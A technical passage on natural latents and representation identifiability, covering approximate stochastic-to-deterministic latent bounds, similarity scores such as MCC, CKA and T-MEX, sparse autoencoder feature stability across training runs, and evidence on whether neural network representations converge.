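For a continuous latent, H(Λ|Λ′) is infinite unless Λ′ determines Λ exactly or leaves only a limited set of possible values. Differential entropy, the usual substitute for continuous variables, depends on the units. Replacing a 10-point pain scale with a 20-point one increases it by one bit, although no knowledge is lost. Describing an error as small in bits therefore requires first specifying how finely to measure the latent.

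In the coin example, suppose we record only which of ten equal ranges contains the bias. After a batch of 1,000 flips, about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range remain, and the best guess is wrong about one time in ten. With a hundred ranges, the remaining uncertainty is about 2.3 bits. But the hundred ranges explain nearly all of the information that the two batches share, while the ten ranges leave about one bit of it unexplained.

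The value claim should determine how much precision is needed. If a doctor would treat pain of 6.1 and 6.2 the same way, rounding to the nearest half point loses nothing. If treatment begins at exactly 6, small errors matter only near that threshold.

### Latents that contain irrelevant noise

The redundancy condition requires each observable to determine the latent. A more lenient version requires only that once we know either observable, the other adds nothing about the latent. Its two errors are

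I(Λ; X1|X2) and I(Λ; X2|X1)

A latent that satisfies mediation and this version of the condition is a stochastic natural latent. One that satisfies mediation and the stricter version is a deterministic natural latent.

Stochastic natural latents can contain noise unrelated to the observables. If we attach a random ten-bit lottery number to the pain level P, the report and the chart are still independent given the pair, and neither adds anything about the pair once we have read the other. The pair therefore meets the conditions for a stochastic natural latent with no error, although each document leaves ten bits of it unknown. If two AIs attached different lottery numbers, both latents would meet the conditions, but neither would determine the other. So the uniqueness theorem applies only to deterministic natural latents.

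The lenient version is still useful, because stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data. Ideally, one would find such a latent and then discard its noise, which for the coin means rounding the bias. However, an acceptable compromise between the errors may not always exist.

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that if an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. In August 2025 they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, in which a stochastic latent with error ε guarantees a deterministic one with error at most about 9ε. They first resampled the latent using only one of the two observables, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. An earlier result showed that this resampling increases the other errors by at most a bounded factor. They then improved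 the latent until no error could fall without another rising, and showed that merging some of its values turned it into a function of the observables.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the resampling result, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. Gillen and Harwood later pointed out that two deterministic latents are always available. A copy of one observable mediates perfectly, and its only error is the entropy of that observable given the other. A constant is perfectly redundant, and its only error is the mutual information. In the earlier example, where two yes-or-no documents disagree about one patient in ten, the copy has an error of 0.469 bits and the constant has an error of 0.531 bits. In Gillen and Harwood's numerical tests, the best deterministic latent never had more than about twice the total error of the best stochastic one.

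In August 2026 Lorell posted a new proof, written in Lean with the help of language models. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proof shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has a total error (the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors) of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Contributors soon lowered the constant to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor posted a lower bound on the constant of about 1.95, slightly above the 1.84 that Lorell's numerical tests had suggested. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

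### What a constant of 96 is worth

The table shows what each constant implies for a stochastic natural latent with a total error of 0.01 bits.

| Constant | Bound on the deterministic latent's total error | Stochastic error needed to bring that bound down to 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,771 | 17.7 bits | 0.000006 bits |
| 698 | 7.0 bits | 0.00001 bits |
| 96 | 0.96 bits | 0.0001 bits |
| 1.95, the lower bound | 0.02 bits | 0.005 bits |

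A bound of 0.96 bits could leave almost all of a yes-or-no concept unknown. Even if the AI's latents mediated perfectly, the Hellman–Raviv bound would allow the best guess to be wrong 48% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

In the ward, a constant latent has a total error of 2 bits, because the documents share the pain level, which is 2 bits. A copy of the chart also has an error of 2 bits, all from the dose. The theorem bounds the error at 96 times the stochastic error, so it improves on these trivial latents only when the stochastic error is below 2/96, or about 0.02 bits.

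Measuring such small errors takes a lot of data. Suppose that at each pain level the report has four possible wordings and the chart four possible doses. In a sample of 1,000 patients, some wordings will accompany some doses more often than others by chance, so the estimated mediation error will average about 0.026 bits even if the true error is zero. Reducing that average to 0.0001 bits takes about 260,000 patients, unless one corrects for this bias statistically.

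The theorem also guarantees that the function exists without identifying it, and Lorell would still like a proof that constructs it. By the mediation theorem, though, a stochastic latent that mediates well determines any deterministic latent with small redundancy errors, so the new latent mostly discards information from the original and adds little.

### Why the errors have to be added up

A small counterexample rules out a stronger result, in which the deterministic latent would mediate exactly as well as the stochastic one and only its redundancy errors would grow. A commenter on Lorell's post obtained the counterexample from the language model Claude Opus 5.

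In the example of the two yes-or-no documents that disagree about one patient in ten, the stochastic latent copies the report for one patient in a hundred, chosen at random, and is blank for the rest. It accounts for everything the documents share about those patients, so its mediation error is 0.99 × 0.531, or about 0.526 bits. Its redundancy errors total 0.01 × 0.469, or about 0.005 bits.

A deterministic latent must now have a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits. The constant latent exceeds this limit by 0.005 bits. Every other function of the two documents has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times those of the stochastic latent. If the stochastic latent instead copied the report for one patient in a thousand, the ratio would be 1,000, so no fixed multiple of its errors works for every case.

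The counterexample depends on choosing patients at random, which lets a stochastic latent be mostly constant and occasionally a copy. A deterministic latent is a function of the documents, so it can't make that random choice. The counterexample would fail if the deterministic latent were allowed another 0.006 bits of mediation error, because the constant would then qualify. Adding the three errors together also avoids the problem, since the constant's total of 0.531 bits is almost the same as the stochastic latent's.

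### Identifiability when the assumptions nearly hold

An identifiability theorem compares models that give the observables exactly the same distribution, and we would need infinite data to know that the match is exact. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) argue that such theorems matter in practice only if they still hold approximately when their assumptions are slightly wrong, and show that some do not.

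They illustrate the difficulty with two classes of functions. An analytic function can be written as a power series, and its values on any small interval fix its values everywhere else. The earlier argument about Gaussian mixtures relied on this property. A smooth function only needs derivatives of every order, and its values on an interval determine almost nothing about the rest. Suppose a hospital has videos only of patients with pain below 3 and wants to know how faces change when pain is worse. If the relationship is analytic, the existing videos determine the answer in principle. If it is only smooth, they do not, and no realistic amount of data could show whether the relationship is analytic or only smooth.

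A similar problem affects piecewise-affine generators. Enough small affine pieces can approximate any continuous generator as closely as one likes, including the swirl from the earlier section, which rotates standardised pain and dose by an angle that grows with distance from the centre. The theorem of Kivva and colleagues covers a piecewise-affine approximation to the swirl, so infinite data would distinguish it from a generator with no swirl. But the two generators produce data that look almost the same, because the exact swirl leaves the distribution of the latents unchanged.

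Buchholz and Schölkopf tested a case like this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. They started the network at the correct solution, a piecewise-linear approximation to a swirl. Training moved it from there to a simple rotation or reflection of the data. The evidence in the data for the correct map was too weak to outweigh the network's tendency towards simple functions.

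Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove a positive result for generators that are close to local isometries. A local isometry preserves small distances, as bending a sheet of paper does but stretching it does not. If the generator of patient images were a local isometry, a small rise in pain would change the image by the same amount at every level of pain and dose. If the generator is exactly a local isometry, and the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, an earlier theorem leaves only their order and signs undetermined. Buchholz and Schölkopf show that when the generator departs slightly from a local isometry, the latents are still identified up to a linear map and a small error. They also show that when the observables are a linear mixture of independent latents plus a small nonlinear disturbance, one can approximately recover the latents themselves.

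Their measure of the departure averages over the range of the latents and weights every part equally, however rarely patients fall in it. Rare states therefore count for more than in conditional entropy, but a generator could still be far from isometric in a small part of the range. The result also assumes that the distribution of the observables is known exactly, so it does not cover the effects of a finite sample.

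*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, by contrast, proves a guarantee that remains exact as long as the disturbance to the assumed structure stays below a threshold. Above the threshold, the theorem only bounds how far the recovered latents are from an allowed transformation of the true ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) includes a tolerance in its definition, calling representations near-identifiable if independent training runs produce the same ones up to a simple transformation and an error of ε.

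### Nearly the same predictions, different representations

Training usually stops when a model's predictions are good enough, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal latents. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues studied this question in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) for a family of models that includes language models and many image classifiers. These models represent the input and each possible label as vectors, and assign more probability to labels whose vectors align better with the input's. If the vectors vary enough to span the whole space, two models with exactly the same predictions have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map.

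The guarantee fails for models whose predictions are merely close in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Nielsen and colleagues showed this by arranging the label vectors around the origin in a different order in each of two models. In both models, each input's vector points most nearly towards the vector of its correct label. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models almost certain of the correct label, so their predictions converge. But labels that are neighbours in one model remain far apart in the other, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

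| Length of the label vectors | Divergence between the predictions | Linear similarity of the representations (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence fell by a factor of almost 9,000, but the representations stayed as dissimilar as before. So two models can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible training score and still have unrelated representations. Two ordinarily trained image classifiers with almost the same test loss showed a similar rearrangement. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses.

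The cause resembles the problem with agony, because the relative probabilities of very unlikely labels strongly affect the geometry of the representation but contribute almost nothing to the divergence. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures closeness by the difference between two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. This difference remains large when the models disagree about which of two unlikely labels is less likely. The paper proves that a small logit distance does imply similar representations up to a linear map.

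A small divergence implies a small logit distance only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared logit distance is then at most

(4 log(τ)²/τ) × divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, much larger than a constant of 96. A divergence of 0.0001 would still permit a squared logit distance of more than 2,000.

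### How the two guarantees degrade

Natural-latent uniqueness degrades predictably when mediation and redundancy hold only approximately, because the uncertainty grows no faster than the sum of the errors. It is much less robust to disagreement between the human and the AI about the observables. In the earlier archive example, a divergence of 50 bits, small beside a million-bit scan, was enough to give two agents entirely different natural latents. Nielsen and colleagues found a stronger failure, in which the divergence can approach zero. Both results show that a small divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar latents.

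| What is only approximately right | Natural-latent uniqueness | Identifiability theorems |
|---|---|---|
| The assumptions about the latents or the generator | The bound grows in proportion to the errors | Some guarantees degrade gradually, some hold up to a threshold, and some fail at once |
| The two models' agreement on the observables | Can fail even when the divergence is relatively small | Can fail however small the divergence is |
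| The precision of a continuous latent | One must choose it before measuring the error in bits | The error is usually a distance or a correlation |
| The treatment of a rare but important state | Can lose it at a cost of about 0.01 bits | Exact recovery includes it, but a finite sample may contain no examples |

For a natural latent, the human can add up the errors and check whether the total is small enough for the claim about values to hold. There is no such general calculation for identifiability. The human needs a robustness result for the particular theorem, and for many theorems nobody has proved one.

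## Measuring how far trained networks recover the same latents

Where nobody has proved a robustness result, researchers can train several networks and measure how closely their latents match. They usually report a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match. But each score stays the same under some transformations of the latents and falls under others, so what counts as a perfect match depends on the score.

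### Four scores for the same rotation

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between learned coordinates and true latents, using the one-to-one pairing that maximizes it. Reordering the coordinates, rescaling them or flipping their signs does not change it.

A linear regression predicts each true latent from a weighted sum of all the learned coordinates plus a constant. R² is the share of the latent's variation that this prediction explains. It equals 1 whenever the learned coordinates are an invertible affine function of the true latents.

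Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares representations through the dot products between inputs. In its linear version, one subtracts the average from each coordinate, takes the dot product for every pair of patients, and checks whether the two models' tables of dot products are proportional. Rotation preserves dot products, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither affects the score. With many patients it equals

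CKA = S₁₂ / √(S₁₁S₂₂)

where S₁₂ is the sum of the squared covariances between the coordinates of one representation and those of the other, and S₁₁ and S₂₂ are the same sums within each representation.

Mutual information, the number of bits that two representations share, is unchanged by any invertible map.

If standardised pain p and dose d are independent and normally distributed, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each with a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with pain and with dose. The MCC is therefore 0.71. R² is 1 because a weighted sum of the new coordinates equals pain exactly. The four squared covariances between the old and new coordinates are each ½, so S₁₂ is 2. S₁₁ and S₂₂ are also 2, so CKA is 1. The table compares this rotation with other transformations.

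| Learned coordinates | MCC | R² | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| d and −3p | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Pain and dose rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 2p + 3d − 1 and p − d | 0.77 | 1 | 0.80 |
| p³ and d³ | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The swirl, which rotates outer points further | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Mutual information is the same for each of these rows as for exact recovery. The cubed coordinates keep pain and dose fully separate, but they have about the same MCC as a mixture. With rank correlations, the MCC of the cubed coordinates would be 1, because cubing preserves order.

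CKA and R² are therefore unreliable for checking whether a network has a single coordinate for pain. All four scores are the same for −p as for p, so none of them can reveal a reversed scale.

### Scores when pain affects the dose

These scores are harder to interpret when one latent influences another. Suppose doctors set the dose to twice the pain level plus some independent variation, and that pain and this variation each have a variance of 1. A coordinate equal to pain then predicts the dose with an R² of 4/5. Yao, Huang and colleagues point out that such a score measures how predictable the dose is, not whether the coordinate contains the dose.

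The MCC has the opposite problem, because it can be high even when each coordinate mixes several latents. If pain (p) and dose (d) are independent, the coordinates 2p + d and p + 2d have an MCC of 0.89. If pain and dose have a correlation of 0.95, the MCC is 0.99, although the coordinates are just as mixed. Yao and colleagues say that mixtures can score 1, but strictly this requires perfectly correlated latents.

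A correct causal graph does not guarantee correct latents either. A standard algorithm found the right graph in 77 of 100 simulated systems where one learned coordinate mixed two latents.

To calculate their T-MEX score, Yao and colleagues use cases where the true latents are known:

1. Use the identifiability theorem to list which true latents each learned coordinate should depend on.
2. For each coordinate and each true latent, test statistically whether the coordinate still depends on that latent once all the other true latents are known.
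3. Count the disagreements between the tests and the list.

If the theorem guarantees a separate pain coordinate, that coordinate should depend on pain when the dose is held fixed, but not on the dose when pain is held fixed. The coordinate p + d fails the second test and adds 1 to the score. A correct coordinate passes this test even when pain and dose are correlated, because pain is held fixed.

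A good representation will not always score 0, because at the usual 5% significance level, each test for a dependence that should be absent gives a false alarm up to one time in 20. With two such tests, the expected score is at most 0.1 if the tests never miss a real dependence.

The earlier simulation with the corrupted confounder had three latents, and the theorem guaranteed a coordinate that depended only on the first one. The averages below come from 50 datasets of 4,096 cases each.

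| Representation | T-MEX | R² for the intended latent | R² for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for 50,001 steps | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Trained for 51 steps | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| The first one, corrupted with the other two latents | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

Corrupting the representation with the other two latents lowered its R² for both of them, so R² moved in the wrong direction.

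Yao and colleagues also tested 2,400 classifiers that predicted whether ants were grooming in videos of groups of three. Experimenters had randomly assigned the ants a chemical exposure. A classifier passed the T-MEX test if its predictions showed no further dependence on the exposure once the true behaviour was known. Among classifiers with over 80% accuracy, those that passed gave significantly less biased estimates of the exposure's effect (p = 0.0047).

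T-MEX thus tests single concepts, and it suits the guarantee of recovery up to permutation and elementwise reparametrization. But both p and −p pass the test, and so does a scrambled pain scale. A representation can also pass because the sample is too small to reveal a dependence. Most importantly, calculating T-MEX requires the true values of the latents, which for pain means labels from patients.

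### Training the same autoencoder twice

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate these things. It approximates each vector of the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers call these directions features and give them names such as "percent symbols" by looking at the text that activates them.

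*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that would justify treating a feature as a well-defined latent. The theorem concerns dictionaries in which every activation vector is an exact sum of at most k features. If different features or strengths never give the same sum, a suitable set of examples determines the dictionary up to order and scale. The number of examples used in the proof is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features with three active at a time, and about 10³⁶³ for 16,384 features with 64 active. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a realistic training run finds a unique dictionary.

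Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn the same features. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An SAE has one set of directions for reading activations and another for rebuilding them. Paulo and Belrose paired the two SAEs' features one-to-one, once with each set, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

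Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from separate training runs on a small model shared only 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a plausible name is not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

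The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly lenient. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so if pain and dose were perpendicular directions, a feature for pain and a feature for an equal mixture of pain and dose would count as shared.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia 160M, and the best type of SAE had an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. This is compatible with the 42%, since an average can be high while many features fall below a threshold. They also chose the settings that gave the most consistent features, and their score is a form of MCC, so it counts a feature and its reverse as a match.

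Common features were much more consistent than rare ones. The 33 most common had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the 127 rarest, which were active at most 2.4 times per million tokens. A feature for a state as rare as the agony in the earlier example could therefore be among the least reproducible, even if that state matters most.

Training runs can disagree with each other even when each recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data built from 80 known features. Each SAE matched the known features with a score of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other with a score of only 0.77, because the spare features gave each run several good candidates for the same true feature.

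Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature of one run had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When they increased the training data to 10 billion tokens, about 8% still reappeared in at most 5% of the runs.

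The unstable features of one run nevertheless occupied much the same region of activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the same data.

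If pain and dose lay in such a plane, successive runs might recover the same plane but with features that mix the two differently. A block guarantee allows this mixing. A person could attach a value to the plane after decoding it, but not to whichever feature was named "pain".

Removing unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions on average. This is somewhat reassuring, but the effect could still be large in rare cases. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, yet automatically written descriptions of them could still score well.

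Good reconstruction does not prove recovery either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of matching features for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, at the same threshold Paulo and Belrose used.

| Training tokens | Features shared with the 500-million-token SAE |
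|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one. In another type of SAE, the best available match for a feature about medical topics, particularly cancer, was a feature about mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes the features converge if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique up to the order of the features, but more data cannot make the solution unique. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of SAE features stay the same across seeds, and recommends publishing their stability alongside the reconstruction error.

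### A linear map between language models

For a language model's whole representation, theory promises more. As the previous section explained, two models with identical predictions match up to an invertible linear map if their vectors span the whole space. To see why, write f(x) for the vector of the text so far, x, and g(y) for the vector of a possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Comparing y with a reference token y₀ gives

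log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If two models make identical predictions, the right-hand side is the same in both for every text and token. Their versions of f can then differ only by a linear change that a matching change to g undoes.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to models with different numbers of dimensions and to cases where the vectors do not span the space. Only part of each representation then affects the predictions. Those parts are still equal up to an invertible linear map, but the rest can differ arbitrarily, so the result would not guarantee that two models share a latent for pain if that latent never influenced the next token.

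The title refers to a consequence for single concepts. Suppose a model reads a patient's report followed by the question "Is this patient in pain?", and a weighted sum of the report's coordinates gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no". If this sum uses only the part that affects predictions, every model with the same predictions has such a sum, so either all of them have this linear property or none do. The weights differ between models, so an engineer has to find them again for each model. The sum tracks the model's answer about pain, which may be wrong.

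Real language models never make exactly the same predictions, and Marconato and colleagues note that many do not even share a token vocabulary. In the earlier result of Nielsen and colleagues, predictions converged while representations stayed unrelated, so the theorem may not hold even approximately for models that make similar predictions.

### Translation without paired examples

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's, without using any text embedded by both models.

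They gave vec2vec a million vectors from each model, made from different texts. It converts both kinds of vector into a common space and back out again. Training rewards four things:

- Translated vectors should look statistically like the target model's own vectors.
- Converting a vector into the common space and back should return the original.
- So should translating it to the other model and back.
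- Two vectors should have a similar dot product before and after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by finding its nearest neighbour among the target model's vectors for 8,192 texts. For text models with different architectures, the nearest neighbour belonged to the correct text between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with about 0% when the vectors were left untranslated.

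This works only because the cloud of vectors has a distinctive shape. If it were perfectly round, like the cloud of standardised pain and dose, nobody could tell the right rotation from any other without paired examples. So the result is evidence that whole representations of text share much of their geometry, but it doesn't identify any direction as pain. It is closer to the kind of similarity CKA measures, which ignores rotation, than to a guarantee that separate coordinates match.

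The translations are also far from exact matches for their targets, with average cosine similarities ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. A similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. A translation that far from its target can still pick out the right text but lose a fine distinction, such as the one between moderate and severe pain.

Performance fell on less familiar material. On patients' medical records, again with 8,192 candidates, translations between different architectures matched the correct record 1% to 60% of the time. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

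### Whether representations are converging

Jha and colleagues took their idea from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is right, an engineer might hope that a concept found in one network will exist in the next.

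*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Much of the dispute is about which score to use. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that larger models can get higher scores by chance. It shuffles the inputs of one model, so that any remaining similarity is accidental, and uses the result as a baseline. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that, against this baseline, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared, while models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

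Agreement on nearest neighbours is weak. Patients with pain levels of 1, 2 and 5 have the same nearest neighbours as patients with levels of 1, 2 and 50, so someone comparing the total pain on two wards could not rely on this kind of agreement.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange such criteria from weaker to stronger in a lattice. They argue that the convergence Huh and colleagues claim lies at the top, while the evidence for it, neighbour overlap, lies near the bottom. They also found that when researchers compare many layers and keep the highest score, the correction for chance can itself remove the trend in CKA. It therefore remains open whether representations converge in the stronger sense.

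Other critics doubt that the agreement comes from reality at all. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Since untrained models have learned nothing about the world, architecture alone can produce a high CKA. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data.

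The training method may also affect whether networks learn the same representation. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang study simplified networks whose layers are all linear. They prove that two such networks learn the same representation up to a rotation, even with different sizes and training data, when they are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking many small, noisy steps. Most of the best solutions do not match in this way, so the agreement comes from the noise in training. The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, and Ziyin and Chuang list at least six ways the match can fail.

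*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests more modestly that models may converge on the structure that generates their observations, which does not imply a single underlying reality. For human values, the source of those observations matters a great deal. Networks that learn from what people write and photograph may well pick up human distinctions, which would help, but they may also share the omissions in that material.

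### Agreement with a patient

None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy in a trained network, so they do not test whether its latents are natural. An engineer could test this by running a network on a report and on the matching chart separately, then checking whether each run alone reveals a feature's value and whether that value explains everything the two documents share. Stability across seeds is a different property, because a feature for the report's wording could reappear with every seed even though the chart contains no trace of it.

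Agreement between networks also does not imply agreement with a person. Suppose two networks learn from the data of the earlier hospital, where half of the patients at pain level 3, the worst level, understate their pain. If both networks recover stated pain, they match each other perfectly on every score in this section. They would also seem to match felt pain well, since its correlation with stated pain is 0.96. But both would place half of the level 3 patients one level too low.
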